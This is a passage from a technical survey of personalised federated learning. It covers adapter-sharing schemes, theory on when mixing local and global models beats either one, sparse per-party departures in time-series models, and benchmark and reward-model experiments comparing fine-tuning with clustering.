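Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FedLoRA-Optimizer*, offer some evidence for treating A and B differently. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of task and compared the resulting adapters with one for all the tasks. A's direction differed about 1.7 times as much as B's, while B's magnitude differed about 41 times as much as A's. They conclude that A's direction holds shared knowledge and B's magnitude holds task-specific knowledge. The result for B fits this, but A's direction could just as well be task-specific, since it varied more between tasks than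 B's did. The method they built on this idea improved on ordinary LoRA by only 0.39% on global tasks and 0.59% on local ones.

A developer can also choose which adapters to share based on their role in the model. In self-attention, queries and keys determine how strongly each part of the input draws on the others, and values and outputs determine what information passes between them. *PFAdapter* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shares the adapters for queries and keys and keeps those for values and outputs private, which nearly halves the adapter traffic.

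### A shared adapter and a private one

Another design gives each party two complete adapters, one shared and one private, and adds both to the frozen layer:

output = Wx + p · (shared change)x + q · (private change)x.

FedDPA combines a global and a local LoRA adapter in this way. FedALT combines a party's own adapter with a "rest-of-world" adapter, and sets the mixing weights p and q separately for each input.

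Yi and colleagues argue that the two adapters should be of different kinds. The shared one has to be small and easy to average, while the private one never leaves the party and can be more flexible. FedLAFP uses LoRA for the shared adapter and RandLoRA for the private one. RandLoRA adds up many fixed random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them, so it can make changes that a single LoRA adapter cannot. Each party learns p and q for every layer and sends only the shared adapter to the server.

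The experiments used four image datasets, with 12 very different parties and 16 training images per class in total. All methods trained roughly the same number of parameters.

| Method | What each party keeps private | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Local LoRA | The whole adapter | 80.19 |
| Shared LoRA | Nothing | 85.22 |
| FedSA-LoRA | B | 85.34 |
| FedALT | One of two LoRA adapters | 85.18 |
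| FedLAFP | A RandLoRA adapter | 86.93 |

Sharing mattered much more here than personalising. FedSA-LoRA and FedALT did little or no better than a shared adapter. FedLAFP did better, but more than half of its average gain came from one dataset of textures, where it scored 78.62% and the shared adapter scored 74.59%. Fixing both mixing weights at one half gave an average of 86.51%, so most of the gain came from having two adapters and little from learning how to mix them. The gain over a shared adapter also shrank to 0.21 points when the parties' data were nearly alike.

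A private adapter helped much more with judging whether two sentences mean the same thing than with classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On the first task, a shared LoRA adapter scored 72.30%, FedALT 88.24% and FedLAFP 88.73%. On the second, the scores were 93.81%, 95.41% and 95.76%. The type of private adapter made little difference on the first task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Breaking the Structural Identity* that two adapters double the memory and computation in each step, which is a problem for parties with weak hardware. The doubling applies only to the adapters, not to the whole model. In the 1,000 × 1,000 example, a second LoRA adapter adds 16,000 multiplications to the million that the frozen matrix needs.

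The objection is stronger against FedLAFP. Its private adapter has few trainable parameters, but its random matrices are large. In the image model, applying them one after another takes about twice as many multiplications as applying the frozen matrix. After training, a party can add both adapters into W and avoid the extra computation, because its mixing weights no longer change. A party using FedALT cannot do this, because FedALT's mixing weights depend on the input.

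Wang and colleagues also want each party to be able to use an adapter sized to its hardware. FedSA-LoRA does not allow this because the server cannot average A matrices of different shapes. FedRoRA, their alternative, keeps one adapter per party and separates its directions from their magnitudes. The server averages the parties' changes to W and extracts the main directions of the average. It then measures how strongly each party's change points along each of these directions, and returns the strongest ones to that party with the party's own magnitudes. The server therefore needs access to each party's individual change, which secure aggregation would prevent.

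Two of the paper's experiments motivate the design. When two parties with very different labels trained separately, their changes to W were almost perpendicular, so averaging them would have worked poorly for both. But when one party reused directions learned on another's data and trained only the magnitudes, its accuracy was close to that of full local training.

FedRoRA averaged 91.44% on four language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.70% for the best alternative. On text generation with a seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.95 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 70.77 for the best alternative. In all the alternatives, parties with the same adapter size receive the same model. The results therefore support personalising the adapter, but they do not test whether one personalised adapter can match a shared and a private one together.

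## When a mixture can be proved to generalise better than one global model

The guarantees for Ditto and the penalised objective cover only training loss. A comparison that includes sampling error is short and exact when every party estimates a single number.

### One mean per party

Suppose each of m parties wants to know its own true mean. It has n measurements with noise variance σ², and the true means vary between parties with variance τ². The local model is the average of the party's own measurements, and the shared model is the average of everyone's. Write s = σ²/n for the variance of a local average. The expected squared errors are

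local: s

shared: s/m + (1 − 1/m)τ².

The two parts of the shared mean's error are the variance and the bias from Donahue and Kleinberg's hospital example.

Now let the party minimise ½(v − local mean)² + (λ/2)(v − shared mean)². The solution puts a weight w = λ/(1 + λ) on the shared mean and the rest on the local one. Its expected squared error is

s/m + (1 − 1/m) · [(1 − w)²s + w²τ²].

The term s/m is the noise in the shared mean. Inside the bracket are the party's own noise, which falls as w rises, and its real difference from the others, which it ignores more as w rises. The bracket is smallest at w = s/(s + τ²), which means

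λ* = σ²/(nτ²),

and the best mixture has an error of

s/m + (1 − 1/m) · sτ²/(s + τ²).

Li and colleagues derive this λ* for Ditto when none of the parties is corrupt. They prove that, for normally distributed data and with no prior knowledge of the overall mean, no method using all the parties' data has a lower expected error than Ditto with this λ*. The proof extends to linear regression if every party's inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread. Ditto and the penalised objective agree in the mean example because all the losses have the same curvature, so both methods use the plain average as their centre.

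With 10 parties, 20 samples each and σ² = 4, the errors are as follows.

| τ² | Local mean | Shared mean | Best mixture | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The best mixture has a lower error than the shared mean whenever τ² is above zero. The ratio between their errors has no upper limit, because the shared mean's error grows with τ² while the mixture's never exceeds the local error. Compared with the better of the shared mean and local training, however, the mixture always reduces error by less than a factor of two, because sτ²/(s + τ²) is never less than half the smaller of s and τ². The largest possible ratio is 2m/(m + 1), which occurs when the shared mean and local training have equal error. With ten parties, this ratio is 1.8. For the three hospitals, the shared mean and local training both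 have an error of 1 at 10 samples each, and the best mixture has an error of 0.67.

A factor of 1.8 can still be useful, because a party working alone would need about 36 measurements instead of 20 to reduce its error to 0.11.

The party also doesn't need to know λ* very precisely. In the middle row of the table, every positive λ beats both extremes, and a λ three times too large or too small gives an error of 0.13. The choice of λ matters more in the outer rows. A mixture beats the shared mean only if λ is above (λ* − 1)/2. When the parties are nearly identical (τ² = 0.02), this threshold is 4.5, and a party that chose λ = 1 would have an error of 0.070, nearly twice that of the shared mean. So personalising can do harm even with a method that would be optimal at the right λ.

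### When nobody knows how different the parties are

Using λ* requires knowing τ², which can be estimated from the local means. These have variance s + τ², but would have variance s if the parties were identical. Any variance beyond s is therefore evidence of real differences.

The James–Stein estimator, which the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, turns this into a rule. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the local means and the shared mean. The rule puts a weight of

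(m − 3)s/S

on the shared mean. If everything is normally distributed, the expected value of this weight is exactly s/(s + τ²), the best one. The server can compute S from the sum of the local means and the sum of their squares, so the rule is compatible with secure aggregation.

In the example with ten parties, the rule has expected errors of 0.073, 0.13 and 0.19 for the three values of τ². Not knowing τ² therefore adds little error, except when the parties are almost identical, where the shared mean has a much lower error of 0.038. This gap shrinks with more parties. With 100 parties and τ² = 0.02, the rule's error is 0.024, compared with 0.022 for the shared mean and 0.020 for the best mixture.

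This estimator surprised statisticians because it helps even when the parties are unrelated. With four or more parties, it has a lower total expected error than the local means, whatever the true means are. If the true means are very different, S is large, the weight is close to zero and the gain is tiny but still positive.

The guarantee is for the total error, so a mixture that is the best possible choice for the group can still be worse for an unusual party than working alone. If τ² = 0.2 and every party puts half the weight on the shared mean, a party whose true mean lies 1 away from the average has an error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 if it worked alone.

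### A threshold between FedAvg and local training

For models with many parameters, Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that seems at first to leave no room for mixtures. They assume smooth, strongly convex losses and parties with similar numbers of samples. Leaving out constants, the excess risk is at most

FedAvg: 1/N + R²

local training: 1/n,

and no method can guarantee less than

1/N + min(R², 1/n).

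FedAvg's guarantee matches this lower limit when R² is below about 1/n, and local training's guarantee matches it when R² is above that, so one of the two is always minimax optimal. This holds for the average excess risk, and also for each party separately if no party's best model is further than R from the average.

The lower limit on the error has two parts. The first is 1/N, which no method could beat with N samples even if all parties were identical. The second comes from each party's own deviation. If that deviation is smaller than about 1/√n, the party's n samples are too few to estimate its direction, and the other parties' samples don't help because their deviations may be unrelated to it. An error of about R² is then unavoidable.

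The mean example fits this theorem. Its threshold is at τ² = σ²/n, where the two extremes have equal error, and the better extreme always has less than twice the error of the best mixture. "Minimax optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor, so the theorem still allows a mixture to have nearly half the error of the better extreme.

The constants can also be much bigger than two. For a single party's excess risk, R² is multiplied by β³/μ² in FedAvg's guarantee but only by μ in the lower bound, where β and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures. If β is ten times μ, the first factor is 1,000 times the second. Much of that gap may be slack in the proof, but the theorem does not rule out a mixture that is many times better than either extreme.

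Chen and colleagues suggest running both FedAvg and local training and deploying whichever has the lower test error, which doesn't require knowing R. They warn against concluding that these two methods are enough in practice, because their analysis omits constants that are crucial there.

### The penalised objective reaches the same rate

Chen and colleagues also analysed the penalised objective, which they call FedProx, but could only prove a weaker guarantee of min(1/n, R/√n) + 1/N for the average excess risk. With 100 parties, 100 samples each and R = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.0011, while the lower limit is 0.0002. They conjectured that the method was optimal and suspected that the gap came from their proof, which couldn't handle very large values of λ.

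Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, proved a version of this conjecture. They measure a party's error by the squared distance between its personalised model and its best model, which for these losses is equivalent to excess risk up to constants. Their bound is the smaller of two expressions:

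C₁/N + C₂R² + 1/q(λ)

C₃/n + (C₄/n + C₅R²)λ + C₆R²λ².

The Cs are constants, and q(λ) grows without limit as λ increases. The upper expression treats the personalised model as a slightly perturbed global model and so improves as λ rises. The lower one treats it as a slightly perturbed local model and so improves as λ falls.

Let κ = β/μ, and let ρ² bound the expected squared size of a single sample's gradient at the party's best model. When R is at most 1/√n, the penalised objective reaches the rate 1/N + min(R², 1/n) if

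λ ≥ max{64κ²β, max(2κ, 5) · μ · (2β²R² + ρ²/n)/(β²R² + ρ²/N)} − μ.

If the parties are identical, the fraction in this condition equals m, the number of parties. That makes sense, because with many parties the shared model is so accurate that letting in even a little local noise would spoil it. When R is above 1/√n, the condition is

λ ≤ ρ²/(nμR²).

In the mean example μ = 1 and ρ² = σ², so with R² = τ² the upper limit on λ is exactly λ*.

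This match shows less than it seems to. Any λ below the limit also qualifies, including zero, which is local training. The condition for similar parties also allows λ to go to infinity, which gives the global model. For τ² = 0.02 it requires λ to be at least 63, although λ* is 10. One expression in the bound only falls with λ and the other only rises, so the bound as a whole is always lowest at one of these two extremes. For τ² = 0.2 it is lowest at λ = 0, with a value of 0.8, although the true error is 0.20 there and drops to 0.11 at λ = 1. Yu and colleagues have proved that the penalised objective is as good as the better extreme, up to a constant, but not that any λ in between is better.

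Their other result is about communication. To come within ε of the solution, their algorithm needs a number of rounds of order

κ · (λ + μ)/(λ + β) · log(1/ε),

while the total number of gradient computations hardly depends on λ. In the two-party example, where β = 9 and μ = 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1 at λ = 0, 1.8 at λ = 1, 5 at λ = 9 and 9 in the limit. L2GD's communication also fell with λ.

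A weak penalty therefore gives very different parties better accuracy in fewer rounds, while similar parties need a strong penalty for accuracy, which takes more rounds. Yu and colleagues suggest starting with a small λ and raising it whenever the validation error stops improving. In their simulation, this reached each level of error in close to the fewest rounds possible.

### More parameters than samples

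The theorems so far require every party's loss to curve upwards in all directions, which in linear regression takes at least as many samples as parameters. Cheng and colleagues study linear regression in the opposite case. They let the number of parties, the number of parameters d and the number of samples n all grow, with the ratio γ = d/n fixed above 1. Instead of bounds, this gives exact limits for the error. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and r is the distance of a party's true parameters from the centre, the limits are

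global model: r²

fine-tuned to convergence: r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

fine-tuned with the best penalty: (r²/2γ) · [√(a² + 4γλ) − a], where λ = σ²γ/r² and a = 1 − γ + λ.

The global model has no noise term because infinitely many parties contribute to it. Fine-tuning removes a fraction 1/γ of r² and adds noise, so it beats the global model only if σ² is below r²(1 − 1/γ).

The same formulas apply to a party that trains alone, but with r² replaced by the squared length of its whole parameter vector, because it has no shared model to stay close to and can only keep its parameters close to zero. The table adds local training and a lower noise level to the earlier example with γ = 2 and r² = 1. The squared length is set to 4, and the local model also uses its best penalty.

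| σ² | Local | Global | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

At the lower noise level, plain fine-tuning also beats the global model. Cheng and colleagues prove that penalised fine-tuning always beats the global model when λ is set to its best value.

More elaborate methods do no better here. Meta-learning only ties with plain fine-tuning, and the objective behind pFedMe has the same limit as penalised fine-tuning, because with so many parties all of these methods find the same centre. This relies on a party's true parameters being unrelated to its inputs. The methods gave very different centres in the two-party example, where the party with the steeper loss also had the larger optimum.

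The factor of two no longer holds in this setting. With γ = 1.25, σ² = 0.01, r² = 1 and a squared length of 5, the global model has an error of 1.00 and the local model 1.04, but penalised fine-tuning has 0.23. The party's samples determine four fifths of the directions almost perfectly, and the global model supplies a reasonable guess for the remaining fifth. Fine-tuning combines the two, which neither the global nor the local model can do alone. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because when a party has fewer samples than parameters, its loss is completely flat in some directions.

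Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on two image datasets (EMNIST and CIFAR-100) and two text datasets (Shakespeare and Stack Overflow). They refitted only the last layer of pretrained networks, which keeps the problem convex. Each method ran for 400 rounds, with 11 repetitions. As predicted, plain fine-tuning, penalised fine-tuning and meta-learning had similar accuracy, which was nearly identical on EMNIST and Stack Overflow. All three beat the global and local models on every dataset.

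Two results fit the theory less well. pFedMe did worse than the fine-tuning methods on three of the four datasets, though in theory it should tie. It is sensitive to its settings, so training may have failed to reach the solution, rather than the solution itself being at fault. On the two datasets tested with different amounts of fine-tuning, accuracy only rose with more of it. This is consistent with the theory, but in theory more fine-tuning can also lower accuracy when data are noisy, and none of the four datasets seems to have been noisy enough to test that.

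### Bounds that do not need convexity

The bounds of Mansour and colleagues cover any class of models, including neural networks. Here d is the capacity of the class, a measure of how many different patterns its models can fit. With a loss between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the excess risk at party i is at most

local model: √(d/n)

global model: √(d/N) + disc(Dᵢ, U),

where U is the pooled distribution. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest difference that any model in the class shows between its loss on Dᵢ and its loss on U. This is a better measure of heterogeneity than R in one respect. Two networks can have very different parameters and make the same predictions, and the discrepancy depends only on how well the models predict.

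These bounds can be too large to be useful. Mansour and colleagues note that a keyboard model may have a capacity in the millions and only a few hundred samples per user. With a capacity d of one million and n = 400 samples, √(d/n) is 50, while the loss cannot exceed 1. The bounds show why a party with little data should join and one with unusual data should hesitate, but a particular party can't use them to determine which case applies to it.

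For mixtures, Deng and colleagues complain that the bound of Mansour and colleagues does not depend on the mixing weight and so can't show any advantage from mixing. Their own bound for APFL does depend on it. For a weight α on the local part, the expected loss at party i is at most

2(1 − α)²A + 2α²B.

A is the sum of the global model's training loss, a term for the distance between the party's distribution and the average distribution, and a term of order √(d/N). B is the sum of the lowest loss the party could achieve, a term of order √(d/n), and a term for the largest disagreement between any two models in the class on the party's samples. The bound is lowest at α = A/(A + B), so a party should rely more on its local part if it has a lot of data or its distribution is far from the average.

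The bound doesn't prove that mixing helps, although the advice is sensible. At the best α, the bound equals 2AB/(A + B), the harmonic mean of A and B, which is never below the smaller of the two. Since A and B are already valid bounds for the global and local models on their own, the guarantee for the best mixture is never better than the better of those two guarantees. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a party can't compute the best α because it doesn't know how far its distribution is from the average.

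### Parties that differ in only a few parameters

The lower limit of 1/N + min(R², 1/n) applies to the worst case, where the parties may differ in every parameter. Often they differ in only some. For example, two shops in a chain may respond to prices and seasons in the same way but differ in how one product sells.

Extending the mean example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 parties each estimate 1,000 means, again with 20 samples and σ² = 4. Each party has the common value for 990 of the means and differs from it by 3 in the other ten. Each mean differs from the common value at exactly one party. The total squared errors per party are as follows.

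| Method | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Local means | 200 |
| Shared means | 91 |
| Best mixture with one λ | 63 |
| Own value for the ten unusual means, shared value for the rest | 4 |

A single λ applies to all of a party's parameters, so it keeps too much noise in 990 of them and removes too much of the real difference in the other ten. Choosing separately for each parameter cuts the error to 1/23 of the better extreme's. To get the result in the last row, the party must know which ten means are unusual. It could find nearly all of them here, because a difference of 3 is almost seven times the standard deviation of a local mean.

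The usual way to find such differences is to penalise their absolute size instead of their square. A squared penalty shrinks every difference in proportion to its size, whereas an absolute penalty sets small differences to exactly zero and reduces large ones by only a fixed amount.

Two papers from 2026 work this out for time series. Both use vector autoregression, which predicts the next value of each of p variables from a weighted sum of all the variables' latest values. Each party must therefore estimate at least p² coefficients, often from a short series.

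In Chen and Zhu (2026), *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series*, each party's model combines a shared low-rank matrix, which describes broad movements common to many variables, with the party's own sparse corrections. The parties first estimate the shared matrix together, with noise added for privacy. Each then fits its corrections alone, with a penalty on their absolute values. Chen and Zhu conclude from their error bounds that this method beats training alone if the corrections are small, the pooled sample is large and the privacy noise is moderate.

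Requiring the corrections to be small is a limitation. *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on k, the largest number of parties that depart from the shared value of any one coefficient. If k is below m/2, the shared value of each coefficient is the one most parties have, however large the departures are. If k can be m/2 or more, two different shared models can fit the data equally well.

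Suppose the shared part consists of a matrix of rank r₀ and s₀ other coefficients, and each party departs from it in s coefficients. Write

G = p·r₀ + s₀ log p and P = s log p + log m

for the complexity of the shared part and of one party's departures. With equal sample sizes, and leaving out constants, Fan and colleagues bound the squared errors by

shared part: G/N + (k/m) · P/n

personal part, on average: P/n + G/N.

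Errors in the personal parts add error to the shared part in proportion to k/m. If k·P is no larger than G, the shared part is as accurate as if all N samples had come from identical parties.

With 100 parties, 50 variables, a shared rank of 2, ten other shared coefficients and five departures per party, G is about 139 and P about 24. The bound for a party's whole model is about 26/n, compared with roughly 159/n for a party that fits the same kind of structure alone and 2,500/n for one that fits all the coefficients freely. These figures ignore constants, so the ratios are only rough. But the advantage over training alone grows with the complexity of the shared part, and no fixed factor limits it. The guarantees also require a good enough starting point and enough local data to provide one.

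Collins and colleagues proved the same kind of gain for FedRep, where the parties share features and differ only in a few weights. In both cases the largest provable gains come from knowing something about how the parties differ, and a single penalty on the distance between whole models does not use that knowledge.

### Choosing λ from held-out data

The optimal penalty λ* = σ²/(nτ²) is inversely proportional to n, which suggests that parties with more data should have smaller penalties. Yu and colleagues note that a party with unusual data would ideally have its own λ too, but they leave the optimal rates for that case open.

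In practice σ² and τ² are unknown, so parties have to choose λ from held-out data. In their experiments with Ditto, Li and colleagues let each party with more than five validation samples choose λ from 0.1, 1 and 2, while parties with fewer than four used λ = 1. (They used smaller values under strong attacks.)

Five held-out measurements are very few for choosing λ. In the mean example with τ² = 0.2, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 lowers the expected error by 0.09. If a party compares the two on five held-out measurements, noise alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.54, so the party's choice of λ would be close to random. It would need about 180 held-out measurements to bring the standard deviation down to 0.09, nine times as many as it has for training.

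Parties can choose a common λ much more reliably. If 1,000 parties hold out five measurements each and average the results, the standard deviation falls to 0.017. Each party needs to send only one number per candidate λ, and secure aggregation can add these up. So it seems sensible to choose one λ for everyone, perhaps scaled by 1/n, and let a party use a different one only if that party has plenty of data. A coarse grid should be enough, since the error changes slowly around the best value. The grid should include λ = 0 and the unchanged global model, so that the comparison covers both extremes.

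### What carries over to neural networks

Nearly all the theorems above assume a convex loss. Those by Chen and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues assume a strongly convex one, which gives each party a single best model. A neural network has many equally good sets of parameters. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. The distance between two parties' best networks is therefore not well defined, and neither is R. The proofs that pFedMe and Per-FedAvg converge for non-convex losses apply only to training and don't guarantee performance on new data.

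The theory may be more relevant when networks start from the same parameters, because they stay comparable if trained briefly. Yu and colleagues tested whether their predictions hold for convolutional networks, using parties with fairly similar data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for local training, the penalised objective at three penalty strengths, and global training.

| Data and network | Local | Weak penalty | Medium | Strong | Global |
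|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 81.94 | 87.53 | 88.93 | 90.32 | 90.98 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 76.33 | 90.91 | 91.02 | 94.21 | 94.33 |
| EMNIST, 5 layers | 61.11 | 62.78 | 64.15 | 66.72 | 66.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 layers | 62.38 | 61.02 | 67.12 | 73.02 | 80.41 |

Accuracy rises with the strength of the penalty in every row, as the theory predicts for similar parties, but the mixture beats the global model only on EMNIST, by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 it is more than seven points behind even with the strongest penalty. A larger λ might have closed that gap, since in theory the penalised model approaches the global one as λ grows. Mixtures can improve accuracy most near the threshold where local and global training perform equally well, and in all four tests global training was well ahead of local training.

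## What experiments show on a party's own data and on other parties' data

Researchers have tested personalised methods on many datasets, but the results are hard to compare because researchers divide the data so differently. *pFL-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) notes that one earlier paper split a set of handwriting data among 205 parties, while another split the same data among 539. The benchmark standardises the divisions and covers 12 versions of image, text, graph and recommendation data, with 5 to 13,203 parties, and more than 20 variants of methods. It also keeps 20% of the parties out of training to test whether a method works for new parties.

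### How much fine-tuning gains

*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a second benchmark from the same year, uses data that already belonged to separate people or groups, rather than data divided artificially. Four of its datasets represent data held on phones: characters drawn by 3,400 writers, posts by about 380,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, photographs of landmarks from 1,262 parties, and TED talks in English or Spanish from 4,184 parties. The researchers trained on most of the parties, tuned each method's settings on a second group, and tested on a third group that took no part in training. Each test party used half its data to personalise the model and the other half to score it.

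The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs. The nearest-neighbour method combines the global model's prediction with the labels of the party's ten most similar samples. The cluster method trains two shared models, and each party uses the one that fits its data better.

| Method | Characters | Stack Overflow, next word | Landmarks | TED talks, next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | 59.4 | 6.2 | 17.3 | 5.6 |
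| Global model | 84.4 | 26.9 | 56.4 | 16.0 |
| Global model, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 28.2 | 77.3 | 16.2 |
| Global model with nearest neighbours | 87.6 | 27.5 | 73.5 | 16.2 |
| Two cluster models | 89.7 | 27.3 | 57.3 | 16.3 |

Local models did far worse than every other method, because a typical party had only 100 to 400 samples. Fine-tuning added 21 points on landmarks but only 0.2 on TED talks, so the value of personalising depends heavily on the data. Neither of the other two methods beat plain fine-tuning by more than 0.1 points on any dataset. The cluster method separated English from Spanish in the TED talks, but running FedAvg twice and letting each party pick the better model scored the same 16.3%.

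The averages hide losses for some parties. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy for about 5% of test parties on characters and landmarks, 14% on Stack Overflow and 40% on TED talks. Some of these losses are probably noise, since many parties had few test samples. Wu and colleagues had to use the same fine-tuning settings for every party. Results on Stack Overflow got worse when each party chose its own, as one would expect if a party has too little held-out data to choose well. Wu and colleagues suggest that a party should adopt its fine-tuned model only if it beats the global model by some margin on held-out data.

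Wu and colleagues also tested parties with more data: 9 sites with brain scans, 23 roadside sensors and 139 schools. They concluded that local training can be a strong baseline for organisations like these, as Smith and colleagues had found for roadside sensors.

### Splits that flatter local models

Many papers still use artificial splits, which can make personalisation look much more valuable. In one common design, each party holds only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A local model only has to tell two classes apart, and would score 50% by guessing, while the global model chooses among ten. In Emrani and colleagues' tests, local models were far ahead of FedAvg with two classes per party but slightly behind it with five, although only the division of the images had changed.

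Much of a party's gain from personalisation on such a split comes from knowing which labels it holds. Suppose the global model classifies a photograph of a cat wrongly, with a probability of 45% for dog, 40% for cat and 1% for ship. If the party holds only photographs of cats and ships, it can rule out dog, and the same model then gives cat a probability of 98%. The party can make this correction by counting its labels, without training anything. A fair test would therefore compare personalised methods with a global model corrected in this way.

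*Personalized Federated Learning Through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation*, by Souza Neto, da Silva Jr. and Cavalcante (2026), shows how much the results depend on how the data is split among the parties. Their method, pFedKDH, shares a network's body, keeps each party's output layer private, and trains the parties' models partly to imitate a shared output layer. The server tunes that shared layer on 5,000 labelled samples of its own. They compared pFedKDH with ten other methods, using 20 parties and random splits in which a smaller setting α makes the parties' labels more uneven. One of these methods, FedALA, lets each party learn how much of the shared model to mix into its own before training. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

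| Data | α | FedAvg or FedProx, whichever did better | Ditto | FedPer | FedALA | pFedKDH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 54.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 42.0 |

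When labels were spread very unevenly across parties, pFedKDH beat the best shared model by more than 30 points on both CIFAR datasets. When they were spread less unevenly, FedAvg beat pFedKDH, Ditto and FedPer on CIFAR-100. Even the large gaps are hard to interpret, because Souza Neto and colleagues scored the shared models on a common test set with every class, but scored the personalised models on each party's own mix of classes. They also did not test local models or a fine-tuned version of FedAvg. All methods had the same learning rate and number of rounds, which gives them equal training but may suit some methods better than others.

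Khan, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning Techniques*, compared ten methods and concluded that those based on fine-tuning handle heterogeneity poorly. They put FedRep, FedBABU and Fed-RoD in that category, all of which split the network into shared and personal parts. They did not include FedAvg followed by ordinary fine-tuning, so their conclusion does not necessarily contradict Motley. They also found that methods which train an additional personalised model can be more accurate but use more memory and computation. Finally, they list what the original papers tested. The FedPer paper compared its method with only one other, the FedALA paper compared its method with eleven, and none of the ten papers reported training time.

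In comparisons that include fine-tuned FedAvg, more elaborate methods improve little on it on average. Fine-tuned FedAvg was the best or nearly the best method on all of Motley's phone datasets, and Emrani and colleagues' four-model method was only slightly more accurate than it. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference between fine-tuning and meta-learning.

### Parties that want opposite answers

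Fine-tuning can work well even if the global model is useless beforehand. Kim (2026) tested this in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* with reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. People disagree about what makes a good response, and opposed preferences could be a reason to give parties separate shared models.

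Kim simulated 40 parties with 1,300 comparisons each. Half the comparisons were between an elementary explanation and a PhD-level one, and half between a humorous response and a serious one. The parties formed four groups of ten:

| Group | Level preferred | Tone preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary | Humorous |
| 2 | Elementary | Serious |
| 3 | PhD | Humorous |
| 4 | PhD | Serious |

On every comparison, 20 parties prefer one response and 20 prefer the other, which is the most extreme form of concept shift. Any single model that isn't given the party's identity must therefore average 50% accuracy across the parties, however much data it has.

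All the models were adapters on a small language model with half a billion parameters. Five parties trained for 30 steps in each of 200 rounds. Kim compared the following ways of producing a starting point, which every party then fine-tuned on its own data.

- **One model:** ordinary FedAvg across all 40 parties.
- **Learned clusters:** three, four or five shared models. Every 20 rounds, each party moves to the model with the lowest loss on its validation data.
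- **Known clusters:** one model for each of the four true groups, fixed from the start.
- **Soft clusters:** several shared models, which the server blends differently for each party.
- **Pooled data:** one model trained centrally on everyone's comparisons.
- **No shared training:** each party starts from an untrained adapter.

Before fine-tuning, the single model necessarily scored about 50%. It was right more than 60% of the time for groups 1 and 3 and less than 40% for groups 2 and 4. Only groups 1 and 3 like humour, so the model had probably come to favour humorous responses. The learned clusters did better in every group, and with four clusters they matched the true groups exactly.

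After about ten fine-tuning steps, the single model had overtaken the four learned clusters in every group, and its lead generally grew through step 80. It also overtook the known clusters after a little fine-tuning, and stayed ahead of all the alternatives through step 240, when Kim stopped. The result was the same when the groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 members.

Kim then repeated the comparison on real preferences, using 144,502 judgements by 34 people on summaries of Reddit posts. The single model was best even before fine-tuning. These people presumably disagreed much less than the simulated groups, so a shared model could already serve many of them.

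This may be because the parties need the same features even though they want opposite answers. To predict any of these preferences, a model has to recognise humour and difficulty. Averaging cancels the parties' opposing preferences about humour, but it need not cancel what they have learned about recognising it. A few fine-tuning steps can then fit the model to each party's preference. Collins and colleagues proved that in linear models, taking several local steps per round preserves the shared features in this way, and Kim's results are consistent with that proof. With one local step per round, the single federated model was about as good a starting point for fine-tuning as the model trained on pooled data, but with more local steps it was better. In the main experiment, pooled training gave a worse starting point than no shared training.

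The comparison with clusters is less clear. With four known clusters, each cluster's model trained for 50 rounds, while the single model trained for 200. This is fair in one sense, because each party did the same amount of work, and splitting the parties among several models also splits the training. But the comparison doesn't show whether a cluster model trained for 200 rounds would be a better starting point.

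The learned clusters were also at a disadvantage because the server updated their models in smaller steps. After a warm-up, it moved a cluster's model only 2.5% of the way towards the model of each participating party, because it weighted parties by their share of everyone's data. It moved the single model all the way to the average of the five participating parties' models. The known clusters used ordinary averaging, so they are the more informative comparison.

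For parties whose answers diverge, a poor score from the global model is therefore not a good reason to leave shared training. They can judge the model better by fine-tuning it briefly and then comparing it with the alternatives. But this only helps parties that have data and can fine-tune. For a new party with no recorded preferences, Kim's single model would do no better than chance, whereas a cluster model would help if the party knew its group.

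### What fine-tuning loses elsewhere

A personalised model may also have to handle cases unlike those its party trained on, and researchers usually test this on other parties' data. A low score does not always mean the model is faulty. In Kim's simulation, a perfect model for group 1 would score 0% on group 4's data, because the two groups disagree about everything. The test is more useful when parties agree on the right answers but see different inputs.

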